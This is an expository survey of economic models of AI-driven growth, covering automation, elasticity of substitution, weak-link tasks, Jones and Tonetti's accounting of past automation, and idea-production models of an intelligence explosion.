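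Edhan and Hellman take the saving rates and the required pace of automation as given, so the condition alone is not enough to judge how close any real economy is to breakaway. They also note that breakaway can come while production still depends on people for essential tasks. Similarly, in Allen's model of Britain, workers saved nothing and the owners of capital and land financed all investment, yet production still depended on labour.

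### Construction time, energy and materials

Output per unit of capital depends on physical facts, such as how much a robot costs to make and how many hours a day it can run. Byrnes points to cyanobacteria, which can double in a day using sunlight and common materials. They show that very fast self-replication is physically possible, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories, and nobody has yet built an industrial system that copies itself without people.

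The accumulation equation also treats new capital as available immediately. If machines take T years to build, today's additions come from investment made T years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies g = s(Y/K)e^(−gT) − d, which gives the following rates.

| Construction time | Growth without delay: 4% | Growth without delay: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7% | 50% |
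| 2 years | 3.4% | 37% |
| 3 years | 3.2% | 30% |

A three-year construction delay hardly matters to an economy growing at 4%, but it cuts growth by two thirds in the economy that would otherwise grow at 90%. Chip factories and power stations now usually take years to build. Machines working around the clock might shorten this considerably, but economic history offers little guidance on how much, because construction time has rarely limited growth. Depreciation matters less in the fast economy. If 30% of machines wore out each year instead of 10%, growth would fall from 90% to 70%.

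Trammell and Korinek doubt that energy or materials will impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, and that share isn't appreciably rising. Humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can obtain them if they have enough energy for mining and refining. How soon energy becomes a limit depends on the growth rate, though. If energy use grew in step with capital, it would take more than 200 years to match the sunlight reaching the surface at 4% annual growth, but less than ten years at 90%.

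Even if machines replaced labour, a fixed input such as land would slow growth somewhat. In Trammell and Korinek's model, with land's share of income constant, long-run output growth equals the growth of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't accumulate. That share is about two thirds today, mostly labour, so 1% technology growth produces 1.5% output growth. If only land remained, with a 5% share, the same 1% would produce 20%. The slowdown would also be gradual, since a thousandfold increase in capital would lower output per unit of capital by only 29%. But if other inputs were poor substitutes for land, output growth would eventually stop, and nearly all income would go to landowners.

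A commenter under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* expected chips and electricity to be the constraint, because the slowest input sets the pace. Byrnes replied that AGIs would redesign products around whatever was scarce, and that human-level intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen, as brains do. The commenter agreed that the problems were solvable, but thought much of the redesign would have to happen one step at a time. They still disagree about speed, and the table suggests that a few years of delay would determine whether such growth was merely explosive or far beyond that.

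### What past estimates of substitution can show

Research on the economy so far mostly finds that capital and labour are complements. Michael Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States and put the economy's long-run elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on individual American factories to estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Their estimate counts both how factories replace workers with machines and how production moves towards factories that use more machines.

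These estimates would not necessarily change as full automation approached. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output requires many tasks, and machines can do a fraction of them as well as people can. Suppose the elasticity across tasks is 0.5 and the economy has 1,000 units of capital for each unit of labour. If 90% of tasks are automated, doubling the capital raises output by about 4%, and an economist would still measure an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling the capital almost doubles output once all tasks are automated.

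Past estimates of the elasticity are therefore almost no guide to an economy in which people do none of the necessary tasks, but they don't support the optimistic view that it will become very high either. Anyone who holds that view has to show that machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, since even a few that they can't do could keep growth slow.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for early signs that capital was becoming a good enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. If it were, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and capital's share of income should rise. The capital share had risen, but most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that no singularity was near. His data predate the wide use of large language models.

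Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which tests like Nordhaus's would give no warning. Suppose firms could already build a robot that fully replaces a worker, but it costs too much. As the economy grows, equipment per worker and wages rise until the robot becomes cheaper than the worker. If capital's share of income is a third and the robot costs $1 million, that happens once ordinary equipment exceeds $500,000 per worker. Until then, capital's share is constant and growth is steady, so the tests would show nothing unusual. Afterwards, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin.

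Trammell and Korinek, whose review has since appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics*, infer that rapid growth with a falling labour share will probably arrive eventually, whether or not current data suggest it is close. The inference seems sound if machines that can replace workers are possible at some finite cost and wages keep rising relative to that cost, but it does not establish when this growth would arrive. In a real economy, some jobs would be much easier to automate than others, so the change would probably be more gradual and leave more traces in the data.

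*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives explosive growth without requiring capital and labour ever to be gross substitutes in the economy as a whole. In its model, doing a task generates data that make machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. When tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep doing the ones where machines lag. Data about those tasks therefore accumulate too, and machines eventually take them over.

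With a fixed capital stock, the last part of this process is slow. The share of tasks left to people declines as a power law, so going from 10% to 1% might take ten times as long as reaching 10% did. If capital can also accumulate, growth becomes explosive, even if extra data bring sharply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. The result assumes that data never lose their usefulness and that enough data would make machines competitive at every task. People who doubt that robots will master some kinds of physical or personal work would reject the second assumption, and the model can't be used to refute them.

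### How much depends on machines getting cheaper

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson calculated what might happen if computers could take over human jobs. He gave labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumed that the weights add up to less than one, so that returns diminish even when all the inputs grow together and the economy can settle into steady growth instead of accelerating without limit. In his model, population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year.

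While computers only complement workers, growth is (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or 4.3% a year. When machines can do people's jobs, labour's weight of 0.25 is added to computers' 0.02, and growth becomes (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or 45% a year. The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If jobs that only people can do keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

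Nearly all of this speed-up comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the second calculation would give 0.01 / 0.23, and growth after automation would again be about 4.3%. Hanson's result is therefore better evidence of what happens when all work gets cheaper as fast as computing did than of what accumulation does alone. He calls his estimates conservative, although he ignores depreciation and assumes new machines are available instantly.

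When the model is changed so that technology improves with production experience, growth becomes extremely sensitive to labour's weight. Lowering that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Such a model is useful for showing that growth could change abruptly, but not for forecasting when.

### Byrnes's trilemma

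In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He thinks three principles cannot all hold: that there is no fixed lump of labour, that manufactured goods get cheaper as firms make more of them, and that the world economy never grows by more than 100% a year for long.

In the accumulation equation, if there is always more valuable work, output per machine does not fall as machines multiply. If machines also get cheaper to build, each machine's output pays for more new ones, and growth speeds up. Together, these first two principles imply growth with no ceiling, at an increasing rate, but not that the rate soon exceeds 100%.

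Suppose the 4% economy had fully automated production, and each doubling of the machine stock cut the cost of a machine by a fifth. Annual growth would pass 100% after ten doublings, which would take about 55 years. The first two doublings would take more than half of that time. An economy whose machines already produced twice their value in a year would grow by more than 100% a year from the start. Byrnes's argument is strong about the direction of change, but the date depends on numbers nobody has measured.

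Several commenters doubted that the first two principles conflict. One argued that the absence of a fixed lump of labour keeps the price of a chip high relative to what the chip can earn, while mass production makes it low relative to the whole economy. On this view, the two would contradict each other only if one capable adult's work stayed a roughly constant fraction of total output. Trammell and Korinek's equation supports this. With perfect substitutes, the millionth machine earns as much as the first and costs no more to build, while its share of the economy shrinks towards zero. The principles therefore seem compatible, but an economy in which both hold can grow without limit, so Byrnes's conclusion about growth still holds.

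In *Four ways*, Byrnes also says that the market for AGI has no equilibrium. A commenter objected that a market is in equilibrium whenever supply matches demand at the current price, and that economists routinely study equilibria that move over time. Byrnes was using the word more broadly. If demand for socks quadruples, the price rises until new factories open, then returns to about where it was. With AGI, he argued, supply and demand would each keep growing in response to the other until solar cells and factories covered the Earth. The dispute is mostly about the word, because in the models above markets clear at every moment while capital grows at 45% or 90% a year. Byrnes says his complaint is more about economists' reflexes than their formal models.

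Another commenter asked who would buy the output, since people consume and machines don't. Byrnes answered that an economy can run on ambitious projects as well as on films and cars, and that AIs could pursue projects their programmers had given them. The commenter replied that this depends on whether the projects are expected to earn a return. If all large companies put all their funds into rockets with no prospect of a return, their owners and lenders would call it a collapse. Capital can accumulate for a long time with little consumption, but while people own the machines, someone has to expect to eventually get something of value from them.

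### Labour, capital or something else

Byrnes thinks AGI fits neither "labour" nor "capital", because firms would manufacture it but it would find its own work. He argues that economists who classify it as capital picture something like an injection-moulding machine and never ask what it might do on its own initiative. Byrnes had criticised the economist Tyler Cowen, and a commenter defended Cowen by quoting his view that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in total factor productivity (TFP).

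Recent models can represent the economic part of Byrnes's point. Edhan and Hellman give artificial labour its own symbol, and treat it as labour in production and as capital when people build and own it. They include no term for the possibility that an input might stop serving its owner, which is Byrnes's main worry.

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, divides the inputs differently. A comment under *Four ways* summarizes his idea that whether an input does physical work or processes information matters more than whether it is human or machine. In Growiec's framework, "hardware" is everything that performs physical action, including muscles and engines, and "software" is everything that provides instructions, including brains and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but hardware and software are complements.

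A power loom replaced muscle, but it still needed a person to watch it and decide what to do. Industrial capital therefore made hardware plentiful while software remained scarce and mostly human. If most past capital was hardware and workers mainly supplied software, the elasticity estimates largely measure how well hardware and software replace each other. That elasticity could stay below one even after AI had replaced human thinking entirely.

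Accumulation would then drive growth only if both kinds of input expanded. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in software alone slightly less than doubles output, while a hundredfold increase in both raises output a hundredfold. An economy that added AI models and data centres without matching growth in robots and factories would therefore be closer to the 4% economy than to the 90% one.

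## Tasks that stay with humans as a limit on growth

In Growiec's framework, hardware and software limit each other because production needs both. Individual tasks can limit each other in the same way. If machines made diagnosis and billing free, the number of patients a hospital could treat would still depend on its nurses and cleaners. Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that is essential to production.

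The idea predates the debate about AI. Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development drew partly on the 1986 Challenger accident, in which cold weather made the space shuttle's rubber O-rings brittle and the resulting leak destroyed the whole craft. Charles Jones recounts this in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

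### How much one abundant task can add

Suppose a product takes two equally important tasks, design and assembly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If D is the amount of design and E the amount of assembly, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/E).

One unit of each gives one unit of output. Ten units of design raise output to 1.82, and a hundred raise it to 1.98. With unlimited design, the first term disappears and output is 2, so making half of the work free only doubles total output. Design's share of income also falls as design becomes plentiful, from half with one unit to 9% with ten and 1% with a hundred.

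*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a general formula for how much output rises when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of costs (s) | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
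|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones (2026) uses this as his main illustration of weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The 33% row is Jones and Tonetti's stand-in for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what labour now earns. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay gives a similar gain, 19%, from automating half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

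The software example covers only the tasks that software already does. AI models are also software, and if they let machines take over work that people do today, the cost of that work belongs in s too. The example shows why better programs for existing uses would add little, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what AI could add.

Computers offer some evidence that the elasticity is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity below one predicts such a decline, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew. Jones gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence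 about computers as people have used them so far, but much weaker evidence about machines that could choose the matrix themselves.

### Steady growth through 150 years of automation

US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as the country adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, none of which visibly changed the long-run rate. Jones considers it possible that growth would have slowed without these inventions. On this view, which he calls pessimistic, AI might only maintain the 2% rate for a while longer.

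In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study AI as a further step in automation. They held the productivity of machines and workers at each task constant and let automation spread at a rate set outside the model. As Jones and Tonetti summarise the results, tasks that machines can't do may limit growth even after most others are automated, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

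Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later added machines that improve over time. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while making machines better at the tasks they already do lowers it. If the two effects offset each other, an economy can automate continuously and still grow steadily with stable income shares. The Kaldor facts are therefore compatible with a great deal of past automation, but one can't use them to measure it.

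### Dating past automation with ChatGPT

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti try to measure this limit. They use official US accounts of output, capital, labour and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also study computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Their latest full draft, from March 2026, is labelled "Preliminary — the numbers may change".

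In their model, either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first but gains later as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Suppose each costs $100 at the time of the switch, and the machine then becomes 4% more productive every year while the worker would have improved by 0.5%. If wages and rental prices stay the same, after twenty years the task costs $46 with the machine and would have cost $91 with the worker.

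TFP growth is then the sum of two parts:

(people's improvement + other sources) + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The accounts don't measure how fast people or machines improve at particular tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from the pace of automation. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year in private business. Some of this growth came from automation letting the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output if tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, to annual growth, slightly more than the full 2.3. People's own improvement and all other sources together therefore contributed at most about −0.1% a year. To produce the observed TFP growth of 1.2%, machines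 must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The calculation depends on which tasks machines take over next. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, these tasks use at least as much labour as the typical task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as difficult calculations, and struggle with what people find easy, such as walking. People do hard tasks slowly, so the tasks machines take over early would tend to be ones that use a lot of labour. The assumption is plausible, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to future work.

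Jones and Tonetti also need a date for the automation of each task, which no official statistic provides. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector, all once done by people, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one about every decade. For private business, the estimated average across tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In their January draft, they called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The instructions printed in the March draft are also some reason for caution, because those for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

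Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Further improvements in those machines would barely have mattered, and at least 87% of private-sector TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. When they stop automation in 1987 instead, the loss ranges from 20% of TFP growth in the computer industry to 57% in motor vehicles.

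The 87% depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. At an elasticity of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. The pace of automation matters even more. If machines had taken over tasks at half the rate obtained from ChatGPT, the minimum gap between machines' improvement and people's would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't calculate the lost growth in that case, but with a capital share of 42%, the minimum loss under their formula would be less than 0.05 points a year. Automation might still have been the main source of growth, but the method could no longer show it.

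Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is easier to defend. Published estimates of substitution between capital and labour include firms' switching from workers to machines within tasks. The elasticity between tasks excludes this switching, so it should be lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of published estimates that average 0.3, and treat higher estimates, such as Oberfield and Raval's, as upper bounds.

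### Growth if history continues, and if it doesn't

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let part of output fund research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks in production and research. Output then rises and funds more research, a feedback loop that Jones calls a flywheel. They run the model twice, once with machines improving as they have across private business, and once with machines everywhere improving as they have in the computer industry.

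| | If history continues | If everything behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement over people's, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060 |

Income can't literally become infinite, as Roodman said of his own model, but the date indicates when growth would become explosive. In the computer-like economy, explosive growth requires machines to eventually take over every essential task, or at least people's share of tasks to shrink towards zero. If 3% of tasks always stay with people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, partly by introspection. The tasks they expect to remain human for at least several decades include comforting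 a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

If historical trends continue, an economy heading for explosive growth and one heading for near-stagnation would look almost the same for 75 years. Modest growth from AI in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence about which path the economy was on.

The historical case is also close to the threshold for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If it is above one, growth accelerates without limit. They calculate a Φ of 0.95 for private business, which with population growth of 1% gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy approaches this rate very slowly. Their rule of thumb for Φ is (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3, where x is the annual percentage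 of human tasks that machines take over and σ is the elasticity. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, increases Φ to 1.3 and makes growth explosive. We can't tell from these data whether the historical pattern ends in an explosion, but they suggest that any explosion would take a long time to arrive.

For the computer industry Φ is about 2, and the explosion still takes forty years. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so an economy that switched to this pattern now would presumably reach the explosion some years after 2060.

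The numbers have changed with each version. In January, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth, and that output in 2060 would be 19% above trend. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast simulation starts at 4.7% and reaches 13%. In every version so far, growth accelerates slowly while people still do a noticeable share of the necessary work, and quickly once they don't.

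Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde writes that the delay may give people time to deal with inequality and existential risk. But Jones also warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because the benefits of AI require improvements in almost every link of a chain, while someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a malicious user hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before automation raised growth much.

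### Acemoglu's estimate and the reply to it

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) also forecasts modest gains, but uses a different method. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of GDP and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total. Jones and Tonetti report his own estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. In a reply the same year, Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year, which would raise productivity by about 7% over the decade.

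That sevenfold gap comes from different judgements about how many tasks AI can profitably do and how much it saves on them. Evidence that AI has become more capable or cheaper than Acemoglu assumed would raise his estimate but hardly affect Jones's argument, because Jones grants infinite productivity on a third of the economy and still gets a gain of less than 20%. Refuting Jones would require evidence that tasks substitute for each other more easily than he assumes, or that AI will soon take over the tasks he expects people to keep.

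### How long the remaining tasks will take

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago, and its parameters come from more than forty years of data, while the important news about AI comes from the last three to five years. Coey considers the model a very reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth.

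One of Coey's objections is that the model doesn't let research shift toward the tasks that limit growth. It assumes that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. But if a handful of tasks held back the whole economy, anyone who automated them would profit enormously, so research would concentrate there. The model does leave this out, but firms had a similar incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the measured pace of automation already includes their response. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes such targeted research more successful than it used to be. Coey thinks it may, since AI can help scientists find and combine earlier work and explore hypotheses more efficiently.

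Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third input that firms can accumulate through investment. This changes the model less than it might seem to, because machines in it are already perfect substitutes for people within a task. A digital worker who could run a kindergarten class would be equivalent to a machine with high productivity at that task. The effect on growth depends on whether general-purpose AI becomes good at many of the remaining tasks at about the same time, rather than one by one as earlier machines did.

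AI might also help people with the tasks they keep, whereas in the model a machine either replaces the worker at a task or has no effect on it. An electrician with an AI assistant, for example, might rewire a house faster. If such help raised people's productivity at the remaining tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth in the economy with permanent weak links would also be about 2%, enough to prevent stagnation but not explosive. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

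The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak at the Manifest conference, accepts most of the model but disputes its dates. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects that around 2030 and reads Jones's slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor also argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that data series ending between 2017 and 2023 are too early to show the effect.

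As evidence, Bayesian Investor cites METR's finding that AI agents can complete steadily longer tasks, and expects the same pattern in physical work. METR's measurements support fast progress on computer work. The extension to physical work is weaker, since a robot also needs reliable hands and has to work safely in places its designers never saw. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after autonomous vehicles raced across a desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. General-purpose learning might shorten such delays considerably, but self-driving cars show how long the last part of a task can take to automate after machines have mastered most of it.

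If energy or chip factories became the scarce input, a low elasticity of substitution would make their scarcity just as limiting as a scarcity of human labour. Bayesian Investor's further claim, that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, is therefore too strong. But an economy can build more power stations and factories, whereas investment can't greatly increase the number of kindergarten teachers. Replacing human weak links with physical ones would therefore greatly raise the possible growth rate, to whatever pace people or machines could build at.

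### Changing the work instead of automating it

Instead of automating a scarce task, firms can sometimes reorganise production so that they need less of it. A factory that moulds a part in one piece no longer needs anyone to weld it. Byrnes similarly claims that AGIs would redesign products around whatever was in short supply.

Jones and Tonetti allow for part of this. Their tasks are broad and permanent, such as tilling the soil, but the way people do them can change, from a hoe to an ox and plough to a tractor guided by GPS. A new procedure counts as a productivity gain at an old task. The model excludes redesigns that make an entire task unnecessary, since each task remains essential for ever. This exclusion matters less when tasks are defined broadly. Redesign can easily eliminate a particular weld, but it is harder to see how it would eliminate the care of a frightened patient. New products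 can also bring new tasks, and when tasks are complements, each new one is another possible weak link.

Jobs usually combine several tasks, so automating one of them can leave the job in place. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today than there were then. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans. A hospital that reorganised its work around automated scan-reading might need fewer radiologists, but it would have to find another way to do the rest of their work.

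*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how the order of steps in a job affects the gain from AI. It models production as a series of steps and lets AI carry out adjacent steps as a chain. Suppose a job has ten steps and AI can do six of them. If the six are adjacent, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once. If they are scattered, someone may have to check and pass on the work after each one, and much of the saving disappears. A model that treats tasks as independent counts the steps AI can do but ignores their order, so it gives an incomplete measure of the benefit.

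Existing patterns of AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps, and that it does more of the work where the steps suited to it cluster together. Their model also implies that returns can dip before they rise as AI improves, much as earlier technologies disappointed until firms had reorganised around them. Small productivity gains from capable AI are therefore ambiguous evidence, since they could mean that machines can't do some tasks or that firms haven't yet rearranged their workflows.

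## Automating the production of ideas

A firm can make twice as many robots by building a second factory like its first, but a research team that repeats another team's work usually adds nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's result. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an algorithm or a blueprint leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that while doubling every input to production at least doubles output, doubling every input to research therefore speeds it up only if the researchers can find different things to do.

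Nonrivalry also makes a good idea worth far more than a machine, since a better chip design improves every chip firms make afterward. But new ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. How automating research affects growth therefore depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

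### The idea production function

In 1995 Charles Jones described research with an equation that most of this literature still uses:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The growth rate of ideas is L^λ / A^β, where A is the stock of ideas and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research at a given time, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

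With λ and β both at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 41%, while doubling the stock of ideas lowers it by 29%. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as ideas accumulate. If the number of researchers doubles whenever the stock of ideas doubles, the two effects cancel and the growth rate stays steady.

Although more knowledge no longer leads to more human researchers, it could lead to more AI researchers. In AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance needs half as much computing power. In the simplest model, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, L grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth then slows if λ is smaller than β, stays steady if they are equal and accelerates if λ is larger.

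The table shows how much efficiency would improve on a fixed stock of chips if β is 0.5. In each row, efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year, which is about the rate Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

| λ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 80 times | 1,700 times |
| 0.5 | 3.0 times | 240 times | 59,000 times |
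| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 2,900 times | infinite after about 9 years |

After one year, the three paths would be almost indistinguishable. The slowest still improves efficiency 80-fold in five years, so a large advance doesn't require an explosion. Real algorithms would also eventually reach a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include this limit in their forecast, along with the returns to research and the initial speed-up from automation. They estimate a 60% probability that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year.

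Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test. Suppose efficiency is 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, while the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. If yearly improvements in efficiency are then more than 1% larger, growth accelerates without outside help, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". In the table's last row, the improvements are 1.1% larger, with 0.5% coming from building on earlier ideas and 0.6% from the additional AI researchers. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They mostly avoid "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for research that no longer involves people.

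### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He did not estimate how strong this feedback loop would be. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion may not follow, since ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

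Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later treated the strength of the loop as a question for economics. In the abstract of his report, reproduced in MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), he notes that several people had written down formulas for sudden speed-ups in economic growth, but hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He proposes that each side in the debate write down a curve for these returns and state which possible curves it thinks history has ruled out.

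Yudkowsky's evidence includes chess programs and the evolution of the human brain. He interprets the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that additional brain tissue became more useful over time, presumably because the wiring improved. He does not think this growth directly measures how intelligence increases with brain size. The argument gives some reason to doubt that returns to intelligence always diminish, but it concerns survival and reproduction, so it can't be used to estimate λ or β for AI research.

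Yudkowsky's main addition to the growth models is a distinction between having more minds and having better ones. He says he is interested in intelligence itself rather than technological acceleration in general. Jones's equation treats better researchers only as a larger number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

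*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency has the same effect as adding automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do tasks that no number of weaker researchers could. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely if AI only becomes more efficient, but more likely if each generation can do work that the previous one couldn't.

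### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Better software can also speed up research in other fields, so an explosion could happen even if the software loop isn't strong enough by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

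Suppose that a 10% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that technology by 6% and in the other by 5%. Neither technology can sustain acceleration alone, because the 6% speedup is smaller than the 10% improvement that produced it. But if both improve by 10%, progress in each is 11% faster, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, measured per 1% improvement, is greater than one, and in this example it is 1.1.

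In the second kind of feedback, AI raises economic output, which provides more money for research. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, the contributions of the loops add up. If the software loop contributes 0.7, training chips and data bought with the higher output contribute 0.2, and additional research chips contribute 0.15, the total is 1.05 and growth accelerates. The same calculation can apply to one company, with revenue instead of GDP. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that AI companies already turn better models into revenue and revenue into chips.

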